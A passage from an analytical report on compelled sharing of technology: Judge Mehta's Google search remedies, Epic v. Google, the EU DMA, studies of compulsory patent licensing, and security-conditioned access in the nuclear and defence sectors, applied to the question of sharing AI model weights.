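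AI companies can still qualify for the data. Mehta included them because chatbots now answer many questions that people used to put to search engines, and Google could otherwise have used its power in search to dominate the newer business. The plaintiffs wanted to cover any product that uses generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos. Mehta limited the definition to products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide range of subjects.

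### Why the data comes with a licence

Google's user data could reveal sensitive things about individuals even after Google has applied privacy safeguards, so Google wanted recipients to promise not to sell or share it. The plaintiffs worried that this promise would stop a small search engine from working with an AI company on a new product, but they could not give an example of when a recipient should be free to simply sell the data.

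Mehta adopted the ban but let a recipient ask the technical committee or the court for an exception. The recipient can use the data both to answer queries directly and to improve its algorithms, as long as it ultimately serves users through a search engine, search advertising or a suitable AI product. It can also sell its own search results, even if Google's data helped to produce them.

Google also wanted recipients to use the data only to serve users in the United States. Mehta removed that limit because a search engine that serves the whole world from one system might otherwise have had to build a separate one for American users. This was sensible for search, but such practical concessions can widen access beyond the country whose law justified it. If the technology were subject to export controls, the same concession could lead the recipient to break another law.

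### Syndication and the falling cap

Syndication lets a rival show Google's search results on its own site while it builds a better search engine. Each licence lasts five years. In the first year, a rival can use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its annual US queries, and it must answer the rest itself or with another supplier's help. The cap then falls over the remaining years, at a pace the court will set after consulting the plaintiffs and the technical committee.

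The rival chooses which queries to send, so it will probably use Google mostly for unusual searches that its own system handles badly. Google cannot let it exceed the cap, even by agreement, because the aim is to make rivals independent and Google could otherwise keep them as permanent customers. The technical committee audits how much rivals use.

Most of the argument over syndication concerned its terms. Google wanted to offer its "ordinary commercial terms", a phrase Mehta had used in an earlier opinion. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promotes itself on privacy, feared that Google would reject unusual privacy protections because they were not ordinary. OpenAI did not want to reproduce Google's page of ten blue links. Mehta mostly required terms at least as favourable as the best Google gives any existing customer. This gives rivals a more definite standard to cite than "ordinary" terms,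 which would have left Google a lot of room to object.

Mehta refused to make Google syndicate its search results at marginal cost, which would have undercut other companies that sell search results and discouraged new entrants. Sharing index and user data is different because it directly corrects the advantage Google gained from its illegal contracts.

Google objected that even the best existing price could be too low. It sometimes sells search results below cost because it also earns money from the Google advertisements that the customer shows. A rival might buy the cheap results and get its advertisements elsewhere. Mehta thought this unlikely and would not protect revenue that Google expected because of its illegal conduct. The objection makes economic sense, but Google had not shown that any rival planned to do this.

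Rivals also cannot use the syndicated results to train language models. Google can apply its usual restrictions on collecting and indexing the results, which helps enforce that limit. If Google believes in good faith that a rival has broken the agreement, it can use its contractual rights immediately, as long as it notifies the technical committee at the same time. For advertisements, Google has to give notice first and may have to wait while the plaintiffs take the dispute to court.

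A rival that signs late still gets a five-year licence. Google wanted every licence to end with the judgment, but Mehta refused because this would reward Google for dragging out negotiations. A company that signs at the end of the fifth year could keep its licence for four years after the judgment expires. The technical committee's reporting duty ends with the judgment, so someone else would presumably have to oversee the licence for those four years.

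### Who counts as a qualified competitor

Only a qualified competitor can receive any of this. To qualify under the final judgment, a company must meet data security standards that the technical committee recommends and the plaintiffs approve, and agree to regular security and privacy audits. It must not pose a risk to U.S. national security. It must also show that it has a plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising.

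Google and the plaintiffs agreed on those basic requirements but disagreed about what should happen after a company qualified. Google wanted companies to reapply every year, because a company could describe an impressive plan, collect the data and then abandon the plan, or could become little more than Google's search engine under another name. The plaintiffs called annual applications "unnecessary red tape" and thought it absurd to make Microsoft, which runs the search engine Bing, keep proving that it was a competitor. They preferred to audit a company when there was reason for suspicion.

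Judge Mehta sided with Google, writing that "audits are conducted in hindsight, not with foresight". A dishonest company might already have misused Google users' personal data by the time anyone had a reason to investigate. He expected established competitors such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to pass the annual check easily, and told the committee and plaintiffs to keep the process simple.

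An annual check also partly covers past conduct, and a company could misuse the data the day after passing one. Its main advantage is that the company must produce evidence or lose its status, whereas under the plaintiffs' proposal someone else would first have had to notice a problem. Recertification adds to the regular audits that the judgment still requires. But it protects syndication better than it protects data, because Google can stop answering a company's queries once the company loses its status but cannot be sure of getting a dataset back. The judgment's data-sharing section has no rule on data already delivered, so the licence will presumably have to require its deletion.

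Google wanted Judge Mehta to decide who qualified. He gave that job to the plaintiffs, advised by the technical committee, because the government is responsible for enforcing the judgment. He also pointed out that Google's proposal would have had a judge assess each applicant's security and business plan, even though Google had repeatedly raised the concern, familiar from *Trinko*, about judges becoming "central planners".

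This arrangement gives the plaintiffs a lot of power. They sued to create more competition, so they could be tempted to approve applicants too readily. They could also turn away a company for political reasons, particularly under the national security condition, because the definition contains no test for it. The committee's members must be experts in fields such as software, AI, economics, privacy and data security, but none needs experience in national security. The Justice Department can ask other parts of the government for advice, but the published terms do not require it to.

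### The technical committee and the right to object

Google's technical committee has five members. The federal government chooses the chair, a group of states led by Colorado chooses a second member, and Google chooses a third. Those three choose the other two by majority vote. Nobody who worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months can serve, and members cannot work for any of these companies until a year after they leave the committee. Google pays the members and any staff they hire.

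The committee can interview Google's employees, copy documents, enter its buildings and study its source code and algorithms. It reports to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years and every six months after that. It must alert them immediately if it has reason to believe that Google is breaking the judgment or trying to get around it. Google tried to limit these powers to technical questions, but Mehta pointed out that Microsoft's committee had similar powers.

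The committee advises and investigates, while the plaintiffs make most of the decisions. Google can object to any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires and have Judge Mehta hear the objection. The plaintiffs criticised this right in their written arguments but accepted it at a hearing in October 2025. Both sides promised to bring only the most important disputes to court. Mehta was openly sceptical but granted the right with "cautious optimism", and Courthouse News reported that he was reluctant to referee minor conflicts.

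The right to object is an important protection for a company being forced to give up valuable property, but it also lets the company cause delay. Judge Mehta tried to limit delay by resolving doubts about the terms in the plaintiffs' favour, as the Supreme Court has said judges should do once the government has proved an antitrust violation. Judges can use that rule to decide how broad a remedy should be, but not to determine whether an applicant's computers are secure.

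### The first year under the Google judgment

Under the September 2025 opinion, reprinted in Picker's *Antitrust Fall 2025* (2025), most of the judgment took effect 60 days after entry, in early February 2026. The provisions on the technical committee applied immediately. The plaintiffs and committee then had 60 days to draft a standard syndication licence and six months to draft one for data. They also had to choose privacy safeguards for the user data, and Google would then have up to six months to put them in place.

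Google appealed and asked Mehta to suspend data sharing and syndication during the appeal. In May 2026 he refused for the time being, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Access was still months away, so nobody could yet say how much harm it would do. But he ordered the Justice Department to give 45 days' notice before any qualified competitor starts to receive data or search results, so that Google can ask again for a suspension.

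The notice period is useful for any transfer that would be hard to reverse. It lets the judge consider the particular recipient and dataset before the data changes hands, but it also gives the owner another chance to delay the remedy.

Meanwhile, the parties were arguing about who could read what other companies told the technical committee. A search engine applying for access has to explain how it plans to compete with Google, and Google needs to know enough about the application to object to it. Some companies worried that Google would find out they had spoken to the committee at all, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2026) by the US Department of Justice and Google.

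Google wanted its lawyers to receive everything the committee had considered along with each recommendation. It argued that it could not defend its property rights without the evidence, and that having to request documents would use up the time it had to object. The plaintiffs offered only material that the committee had relied on for the important parts of its recommendation, excluding anything that just repeated other evidence. For example, they argued that if a company suggested a rate for reducing the syndication cap and the committee reached the same figure entirely through its own tests, Google would not need to see what the company sent.

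In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of May 29, Mehta largely agreed with the plaintiffs. Companies might tell the committee less if Google automatically saw everything, and the committee could not do its job without those companies' help. Google had found no legal authority for giving a company that had already lost its case the same access to evidence it would have had before trial. Google can still ask for more information and take a refusal to court.

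The hardest question was who could see applicants' business plans. Colorado and its allies wanted to keep the plans from everyone connected with Google, including its outside lawyers, unless the judge had first examined them in private and ordered their release. Google wanted its outside lawyers to see every plan automatically. Mehta chose a compromise from the Justice Department, under which Google can get the information behind a recommendation only if it believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object. Some applicants may be such obvious competitors that nobody at Google needs to read their plans.

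If Google wants to show confidential information to more of its people, the company that supplied it can object, and Google can then go to court. Judge Mehta ruled that a company that does not reply loses its right to object. This keeps minor requests out of court, but a small company could lose that right by missing an email.

### The appeals

Google is appealing both the remedy and the finding that it broke the law. It argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. It also challenges the remedy's data-sharing and syndication requirements and its inclusion of AI products. If Google gets the finding of liability overturned, the sharing duties will end too.

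The plaintiffs cross-appealed because they think the remedy is too weak. They want the appeals court to reverse Mehta's refusal to ban payments for default placement. The states argue that without a ban, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Data sharing will not help a rival much if Google can outbid it for every phone and browser.

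The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on October 21, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Apple and DuckDuckGo among the companies that have submitted their own arguments. The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing by then. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides had asked the court to give the case priority and hear it as soon as December 9. The appeals were therefore still undecided at the start of December 2026, a year after the final judgment.

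Disputes have continued in Mehta's court too. Google complains that the plaintiffs are demanding measures beyond the judge's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Security screening in *Epic v. Google*

Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Google over its app store for Android phones. After a jury found that Google had broken antitrust law, Judge James Donato ordered the company in October 2024 to let rival app stores offer the apps in its catalogue and to distribute those stores through its own. An appeals court upheld the order in July 2025.

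Donato let Google check that rival stores and their apps were safe, but only through measures comparable to those it already used for its own store. If a rival challenged a requirement, Google had to prove it was strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. Google could charge a reasonable fee based on the actual cost of the checks. A three-person technical committee would consider disputes before they reached the judge. Each company would choose one member, and those two would choose the third.

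In November 2025 Epic and Google asked Donato to replace parts of the order with a system they had negotiated. Google would create a programme for registered app stores, which users could install easily from the web, and could set reasonable requirements for joining. Either version would therefore allow security screening. The original terms are stricter because Google bears the burden of proof and its demands on rivals are compared with how it treats its own products.

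An unsafe app store can do a lot of harm, but Google can block it or remove its apps once somebody discovers the danger, so it is more reasonable to let rivals in and argue about particular security rules afterwards. The search judgment requires companies to be screened before they receive anything, which suits user data better because Google can't reliably take the data back.

### The Digital Markets Act

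The European Union has tried to avoid some of this litigation by imposing duties in advance. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to very large platforms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, without requiring proof that they abused their position. Google and several others have had to comply since March 2024.

Article 6(7) requires the owner of an operating system or virtual assistant to give other companies free and effective access to the same features its own products use. The owner can protect the system's integrity, but only with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified. Article 6(11) requires Google to share data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with other search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google must anonymise any personal data.

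Anonymising search data can remove much of its value. Google decided to share only queries that a minimum number of users had entered, since a rare query might identify the person who entered it. DuckDuckGo said this left out about 99 percent of queries, including the unusual ones that small search engines most need help with. Mehta's judgment makes the number of data releases depend partly on how useful the data remains after the privacy safeguards, but it does not specify how much usefulness rivals should give up for privacy.

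In January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Google has to do under the DMA, and set itself six months to complete them. One concerned giving rival AI services the same access to Android features as Google's own assistant, Gemini. The other concerned search data, including how Google should anonymise it and whether companies that offer chatbots can receive it. The DMA had set out these duties in advance, and they had been in force for almost two years, but the details still had to be argued over.

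The DMA also has no equivalent of the qualified competitor. A search engine does not have to prove each year that it still plans to compete, and Article 6(11) does not exclude companies that pose a national security risk. Google can put security conditions in its data licence, but the Commission has to judge whether they are fair. The American system takes longer to give a rival access and gives the government more control over which rivals receive it.

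### Time, expertise and disputes

The Google search case began in October 2020, and in May 2026 Mehta still described compelled access as months away. A frontier model would not keep much of its value over such a period, though search data may, because many web pages and search habits last for years. The six months allowed for drafting a data licence is twice the three-month lead that Raschka calculated for the best closed models over the best open one. A court could save some of that time by preparing standard licences, security rules and a committee in advance.

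Finding members for the committee would be difficult, because most people who understand how to run and protect a frontier model work for a company that develops one. Under the rules in the Google case, they would have to leave that job at least six months before joining the committee, and they could not work for any competing company for a year afterwards. They would lose touch with a fast-moving field in the meantime. Relaxing the rules would produce a better-informed committee, but its members might soon work for a company whose application they had approved.

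Technical committees have been most useful for questions they can test. Microsoft's committee could check whether documentation was complete by trying to build software from it. Google's committee can measure how often a rival uses syndicated results. Deciding whether a company sincerely intends to compete or poses a risk to national security will be much harder, and those questions are the most likely to reach the judge.

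## What forced licensing has done to invention

Invention increased after two large episodes of forced licensing in the United States. The government opened thousands of German chemical patents to American firms after the First World War, and in 1956 it made AT&T license its whole patent portfolio without royalties. The usual objection to forced licensing is that firms will invest less in new inventions, or hide more of what they discover, if a government can take the ones that succeed. Bayer made this argument about Natco's cancer drug, but a single licence could not settle it. The two American episodes are better evidence, although neither was a permanent policy of taking each new success.

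### What the objection predicts

A firm will pay for research if it expects to earn more than the research costs. Suppose a project costs C and succeeds with probability p. Success is worth V if the firm keeps the invention to itself, and a smaller amount, L, if the state makes it share. If the firm thinks it will have to share a successful invention with probability q, the project is worth starting only when:

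p × [(1 − q) × V + q × L] > C

A hypothetical project costs $1 billion and has a 50 percent chance of success, with V at $2.4 billion and L at $800 million. With no risk of forced sharing, the expected return is $1.2 billion and the firm goes ahead. If that risk, q, is 25 percent, the expected return falls to $1 billion and the project only breaks even, so a slightly higher risk would stop it.

The q in this formula is what the firm expects to happen to its *next* invention. Seizing an existing invention reduces future research only if it makes firms expect more seizures or leaves them short of money. A study of a one-off seizure could therefore find no harm even if a permanent policy would do a lot of harm.

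The formula also leaves out what the firm would earn without inventing anything. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to invent than a competitive firm, because profits from its new product partly replace profits it already earns. A compulsory licence that lets rivals in puts those existing profits at risk anyway, and a better product may be the best way to protect them. Joseph Schumpeter, however, had argued that large firms in concentrated markets invent more because they can recover the cost. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017) accept in *Compulsory licensing and innovation* that theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger.

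### German patents in American hands

The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let American firms use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort. In November 1918, a week before the armistice, Congress authorised the government to confiscate all such patents. The Chemical Foundation then granted American firms non-exclusive licences, mostly between 1919 and 1922. Many of the patents covered dyes and explosives, so this was partly a transfer of dual-use technology.

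Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, studied how the licences affected American invention. The US patent office sorts patents into narrow subclasses, and 336 chemical subclasses contained at least one licensed German patent. Moser and Voena compared the change in American patenting after 1918 in those subclasses with the change in 6,912 subclasses in the same broad fields that had no licensed German patents. New tariffs and better chemistry teaching should have affected both groups, so the comparison removes much of their influence.

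American inventors obtained about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed subclass than expected from the comparison. The average subclass had 0.62 patents a year in this period, so the increase was around 20 to 25 percent. French inventors, who could not get the licences, did not patent more in the licensed subclasses, which makes it less likely that those subclasses were simply promising areas of chemistry.

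The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. American firms chose which patents to license, and they may have picked fields where they already expected to do well. Moser and Voena tried to correct for this by using all the patents that firms could have licensed, and the corrected estimates were similar or larger. The estimates depended more on how they counted patents. The patent office often files one patent under several subclasses, and when Moser and Voena counted patents only under their primary subclass, the increase fell to 8 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

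### Why the licensees needed years

The extra American patents first appeared in significant numbers in 1927, and the full effect began in 1931. Allowing for the two or three years the patent office took to grant a patent, American chemists must have made most of the extra inventions at least six years after their firms got the licences.

They spent much of that time learning to make things the Germans already made. Du Pont's first batches of synthetic indigo came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company had acquired Bayer's machinery as well as its patents, but the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody left could work the machines. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, detailed the temperatures and pressures but not the catalyst, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process. Permission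 to use a patent was of little use without the know-how to apply it, as was also the case with mRNA vaccines a century later.

Licensees seem to have become inventors by learning to make the products. Du Pont's own licences raised its later patenting in the same subclass about four times as much as licences held by other American firms did. This evidence is only suggestive, because Du Pont may have sought licences where it was already planning research. But it fits the delay and suggests that the benefit came from making the products as well as from having the right to make them.

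### What the German firms did

Moser and Voena studied the firms that received the technology, but testing the objection requires looking at the firms that lost it. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, a 2015 working paper by Baten, Bianchi and Moser, does this using records of 79,591 chemical patents in Germany between 1900 and 1930. It divides the patents into 212 fields, of which 101 included at least one patent that the Americans had licensed.

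After accounting for the difference before 1919, German inventors applied for about three more patents a year in each of those fields than in the others, a 28 percent increase. Some firms might have been filing weak patents to obstruct competitors, so the study separately counted patents whose owners had paid to renew them for at least five years. Few owners would have paid the high renewal fees for a worthless patent. The number of these renewed patents rose by 17 percent.

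The study then compared 50 firms whose patents the Americans had licensed with 4,764 other German firms. In the licensed fields, the 50 firms increased their patenting by 91 percent relative to the others. The estimate drops to 35 percent without the years after 1924, when the largest chemical companies combined to form IG Farben and divided up their specialities. Both figures count against the idea that a firm gives up on research when it loses control of an invention.

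Some of the rise may have had other causes. Patenting may already have been growing slightly faster in the licensed fields before 1918, although adjusting for this made the estimated effect larger. The rise also varied by field. In azo dyes, which had the most licensed patents (436), German patenting fell from about 29 a year to 24, probably because dye makers had built too many factories during the war.

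The German firms had also lost only their American patents. They could still enforce their patents at home, and their factories and staff were intact. If they feared another seizure, they could have kept new inventions out of the American patent system. Moser and Voena's counts of US chemical patents granted to German inventors give some idea of whether they did:

| Year | All chemical fields studied | Subclasses with licensed patents |
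|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 259 | 103 |
| 1919 | 32 | 2 |
| 1925 | 199 | 58 |
| 1930 | 353 | 103 |

German firms clearly resumed patenting in the United States, which is evidence against a general retreat into secrecy. By 1930 their American patenting overall was more than a third above its 1911 level, but in the licensed subclasses it had only returned to that level. Stronger American competition, the surplus of dye factories, or some lasting caution about patenting in a country that had confiscated similar inventions could explain the gap, and the patent counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

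Evidence on drug companies is thinner. Colleen Chien's *Cheap Drugs at What Price to Innovation?* (2003) compared patenting and other signs of research before and after six compulsory licences on drug patents in the 1980s and 1990s, and found no uniform decline. This is evidence against the claim that such licences always reduce research, but six cases are too few for a reliable average, and a before-and-after comparison doesn't measure how much the companies would have invented without the licences.

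### AT&T's patents after 1956

AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network, made its own equipment through its subsidiary Western Electric, and owned Bell Labs, probably the best industrial laboratory in the world. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep the company whole. The consent decree of January 1956 left it intact but required AT&T to license its existing patents free of charge and its future ones for reasonable royalties, and to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

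The decree opened 7,820 Bell patents. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that the decree led to a lasting increase in invention, but only outside telecommunications. They measured invention by counting how often later patents cited the Bell patents, since inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on. Their 2017 working paper of the same title compares 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and field that had the same number of citations before the lawsuit.

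Other companies cited the Bell patents 17 percent more between 1955 and 1960 than the comparison predicted. Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 percent, and everyone else by about 6 percent. Before the decree, Bell preferred to trade licences with companies that had useful patents, and new companies had little to offer. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had such agreements, so the decree excluded them from the free licences. Their citations of Bell's patents did not increase, which suggests that the patents had not simply become more useful to everyone.

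The increase began slightly before the decree, once its likely terms were known, whereas American chemical firms had taken most of a decade to respond. Electronics companies in the 1950s already employed people who could use the patents, and the decree also required Bell to provide technical information. Foreign companies, which could use the patents but did not get technical help, responded less.

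### Why telecommunications did not benefit

About 42 percent of the Bell patents were mainly useful for telephone equipment, the market the government had wanted to open. Watzinger and colleagues found almost no additional invention in that market. Competitors could now use Bell's patents to make telephones, but the local Bell companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones to the network. A witness told Congress it was "rather a useless thing" to be allowed to make a product that nobody could buy.

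Outside telecommunications, Bell supplied technology but did not control the customers, so a company making measuring instruments or car parts could use a Bell patent and sell the result to anyone. Bell's own patenting in telecommunications showed no sign of slowing, which is evidence against a possibility Watzinger and colleagues considered, that there was little left to invent in the field.

This is strong evidence that a licence does not help much when the patent owner controls the route to market. It is less clear that the telephone market would have become inventive if the government had broken up AT&T in 1956, because no comparable market received both remedies at the time.

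### How AT&T responded

AT&T did not cut its research much. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960, and AT&T's research spending stayed at about half a percent of operating revenue. AT&T built on its own earlier patents slightly less often, but other companies' use of them rose by more than AT&T's fell. AT&T also moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter.

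AT&T was an unusual company, however. Regulators set the return it could earn on its investments, so it had little to gain by spending less on research. It could still charge for new patents. And because it did not compete in the industries that benefited most, it lost little income there under the decree. Watzinger and colleagues say this let them measure the effect of greater competition without any offsetting disincentive. For the same reason, the study does not test the objection as it would apply to a company forced to help its direct competitors.

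The decree freed only patents issued before it, and from early 1955 Bell's pending applications started to come out of the patent office more slowly than similar ones from other companies. Bell had apparently learned about the cut-off and was delaying its patents so that it would give up fewer of them. This is the clearest sign of hiding in any of these studies, and the deadline in the order prompted it.

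### The transistor and the price of a licence

Bell had licensed its most important invention before the decree. In 1952, while it faced the antitrust case, the company offered to license its transistor patents to anyone who paid a $25,000 advance on royalties. It also taught licensees how to make transistors, and more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day course that April. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, learned about transistors at one of Bell's training events.

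*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2022) found that the licences and the courses both helped the technology spread. A 2021 version of the study compares 72 transistor patents with other companies' patents matched by year, field and earlier citations. Citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135 percent relative to the comparison group, compared with 17 percent for Bell's patents in general. People who had attended the courses increased their inventing the most relative to their earlier output, but most of the additional patents came from people who had not attended.

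When the 1956 decree reduced the transistor royalty to zero, there was no further increase. Nagler and colleagues conclude that access and teaching mattered more than price. This is probably right for the royalties Bell was charging. But Bell had already cut its rate from 5 percent of the selling price to 2 percent in 1953, so the effect of removing the last 2 percent is weak evidence of what would happen at a royalty of 20 percent.

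The comparison is also difficult because nothing else invented at the time was much like the transistor. Nagler and colleagues tried several other methods and got similar results, but they could not establish whether licensing produced more inventions or just made them happen sooner. Because the owner granted the licences voluntarily, though under government pressure, the study is better evidence about how to transfer a technology than about what happens when an owner resists.

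### One seizure or a permanent policy

These studies make it hard to defend the claim that forced licensing always discourages invention. More recent work supports the same conclusion for the companies that gain access. *Patents, Freedom to Operate, and Follow-on Innovation* (Gaessler, Harhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines patents that opponents challenged at the European Patent Office. According to Nagler and colleagues, who cite a 2019 version of the paper, cancelling a patent had a sizeable effect on later invention by others. The Gaessler study does not test how patent owners respond to the prospect of repeated compulsory licences.

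The objection is much stronger against a permanent policy. Baten and colleagues stress that German firms saw the American seizure as a one-off response to a war, and warn that firms may invest less if they expect it to happen again. A government always has a reason to do it again, because sharing an existing invention brings immediate benefits and cannot undo the research that produced it. A government might sincerely promise to use compulsory licences only in emergencies and then find the next case just as tempting. The q in the formula therefore reflects what firms think the government will do, whatever it has promised.

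Open models catch up so quickly that an order covering AI models would have to include future models too. These studies are least reassuring about that kind of repeated sharing.

### What carries over to model weights

The American chemical firms had to learn a great deal before they could use a German patent, whereas a properly equipped company could use a set of model weights almost immediately. A rival would therefore benefit, and the owner would lose, much sooner. But running a model teaches the recipient little about how to train the next one. A company that used the weights only to sell the same service at a lower price would gain customers but not the kind of skill that Du Pont built up, though it could learn more by studying the weights or adapting them to a new field.

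The short life of a frontier model also makes the timing of a transfer unusually important. Suppose a developer has a six-month lead that brings in an extra $200 million a month, and sharing the weights would end that lead. A transfer on the first day would cost the developer $1.2 billion. A transfer after five months would cost $200 million, but the recipient would get the model only about a month before it could download something comparable for free. Waiting protects the developer's incentive by removing most of the benefit to the rival. A patent lasts for years, so a court has far more room to find a date that suits both sides.

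Bell's delayed patents suggest how a developer might respond to a badly drafted order. If the duty to share began when a model went on sale, the developer could keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one. If the duty covered only models trained before a certain date, the developer could postpone its next training run until after that date. The developer could also disclose as little as possible about the software needed to run the model well. Patent counts would not reveal any of this, because developers already keep their weights secret.

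The telecommunications result matters most where a developer controls more than the model. If the developer also owned the cloud service a rival depended on, or the office software through which most people used AI, it could keep the rival out much as Bell did, even after handing over the weights. Companies in other industries could more easily create something new with the weights, but many of them can already buy hosted access, so the gain from a transfer would be smaller than from opening a patent that Bell had refused to license.

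None of the studies measured misuse. They counted patents and citations, which don't distinguish a better explosive from a better dye. The shortage of know-how that held back honest licensees in the 1920s would also have held back anyone who meant harm. Someone who stole a German patent file from Du Pont would have made green indigo instead of blue. That shortage would be less of an obstacle to someone who stole an AI model's weights, because the thief would already have a working model.

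## Access under security conditions in defence, nuclear and biological technology

Governments cannot rely on a lack of expertise to keep technology from people who would misuse it. When they have given others access to dangerous or military technology, they have usually limited who could receive it or how much they received. The United States did this with nuclear patents and with parts of its satellites and missiles, and European governments did it with uranium enrichment equipment. Patent law places similar limits on access to microbes.

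### Compulsory licences for nuclear patents

Until 1954 the US government kept nuclear technology almost entirely to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build and run reactors, but much of the information they needed stayed secret, and only a few contractors had seen it. Congress worried that those contractors could gain harmful monopolies, so Section 153 of the Act provided for compulsory patent licences. The section is still in the U.S. Code, under *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*.

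The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" after offering the owner a hearing. It had to find that the invention was of primary importance in producing or using atomic energy or special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and that licensing the invention was of primary importance to the purposes of the Act. The Commission could then use the invention itself. Anyone else could apply for a non-exclusive licence, but only for an activity the Act authorised them to carry out.

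An applicant could also ask for a licence to a patent that the Commission had not declared, but only if the applicant held or had applied for a licence or permit to handle nuclear material, run a reactor or do similar work. The applicant had to explain what it wanted the invention for, how it had tried to get a licence from the owner, and how a refusal would affect its work. The Commission had to send this information to the owner within 30 days and hold a hearing within 60 days of the application. If it found that the owner had not offered reasonable terms, and that the invention, the licence and the applicant's work were all important enough, it had to grant a licence for the stated purpose.

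A company could therefore apply for a patent licence while its nuclear licence was still pending. That was not especially risky, because the patent licence did not exempt the company from the rest of the Act. The company still needed separate permission to possess plutonium and gained no right to see secret information. The Act also prohibited patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons.

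This division of labour works because a published reactor patent is of little use without nuclear material, which the government can control separately. No US law requires a licence merely to run an AI model, so a court that ordered a developer to share its model could not assume that another agency had checked the recipient.

The patent owner was entitled to a reasonable royalty. If the owner and the licensee could not agree on the amount, the Commission set it, taking into account any federal money that had helped develop the invention. The owner could not get an injunction against a licensee. If the owner sued, it could recover only the royalty, plus interest, costs and reasonable legal fees.

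There is no known case of a licence under section 153. The Act gave the government a claim to inventions made under government contracts, so it probably already controlled many of the patents that a new company would have needed. The threat of a compulsory licence may also have encouraged owners to negotiate, but that effect can't be measured from the licensing record. Congress extended the section four times, by five years each time, and then let it lapse for new inventions. It covers only patents applied for before September 1, 1979, practically all of which have expired. Section 153 is a useful example of how to write such a law, but it provides no evidence of how well one works.

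### Sensors for spy satellites

Northrop Grumman agreed in 2002 to buy TRW, another defence contractor, for about $7.8 billion. Northrop was one of two companies that could supply the radar and infrared sensors for American reconnaissance satellites. TRW was one of the few that could act as prime contractor, the company that designs the whole system and chooses the suppliers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2002) explains that after the merger, Northrop could refuse to sell its sensors to TRW's rivals or give them worse terms. Northrop would also choose the winner of a contest that TRW was already running between Northrop and its only competitor to supply sensors for a missile-tracking system called SBIRS-Low.

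The Justice Department normally tries to block a merger like this or make the company sell one of the businesses. The Defense Department, the only customer for these satellites, thought the merger could benefit its space programmes. The two companies therefore accepted a consent decree, which the court entered in June 2003.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) allowed any company competing to sell satellite systems directly to the US government to ask Northrop for its sensors. Northrop had to negotiate in good faith and treat the rival no worse than its own team on price, schedule, quality, staff, technology and other matters. Northrop was entitled to commercially reasonable payment. Along with the sensor, the rival received the technical information that suppliers customarily provide, so that it could design a satellite around the sensor, but not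 the means to make the sensor itself. If Northrop and a rival developed something together for a particular contract, Northrop did not have to share the results with the other teams bidding for that contract.

Northrop could also ask to turn companies away if too many wanted its help. Lockheed Martin objected, but the U.S. Department of Justice replied that Northrop's resources were limited and that making it work with everyone could leave the military with inferior products. The same problem would arise if a court ordered an AI developer to help several rivals run its model, because the rivals would have to share the time of a few specialists.

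Rivals also had to tell Northrop a good deal about their satellites, so the decree required a firewall between its sensor business and the former TRW satellite business. The two businesses had to use separate communications networks and buildings. Northrop had to try to avoid moving staff between them, and anyone who did move had to acknowledge the restrictions first. Neither business could give the other any confidential information from an outside company.

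The Secretary of Defense appointed a government employee as compliance officer. Northrop could not object to the choice and had to pay for any outside help the officer hired. The officer could question staff, copy documents and enter buildings. Northrop needed the officer's approval before choosing its own sensor for a satellite or signing a teaming agreement with a rival. If the officer found that Northrop had favoured itself, the Secretary of the Air Force could choose the supplier or dictate the terms, usually within five or ten business days. The court could also fine Northrop up to $10 million for each violation.

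The technical committee in the Google case mostly advises, and disputes can go back to a judge. The Air Force could settle a dispute about satellites much faster because it was buying them and knew what it wanted. An AI developer has millions of customers, and no single customer could make such decisions for the rest.

The decree contained few provisions for protecting the technology. Anything Northrop handed over was subject to "appropriate confidentiality agreements" covering secrets, sensitive national security information and technology controlled by US arms export rules. The decree did not include a security test for the companies asking for sensors, and hardly needed one, since a company must obtain a security clearance before it can work on a classified satellite.

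It is hard to tell how much the decree achieved. The two satellites that came out of SBIRS-Low carried a sensor from Raytheon, Northrop's competitor, but Northrop might have chosen it without the decree, since Raytheon had been TRW's partner on the project before the merger. The Pentagon cancelled the other main programme, a radar satellite, in 2008. The decree was due to last seven years, and there is no public record of the court fining Northrop under it.

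### Rocket motors for missiles

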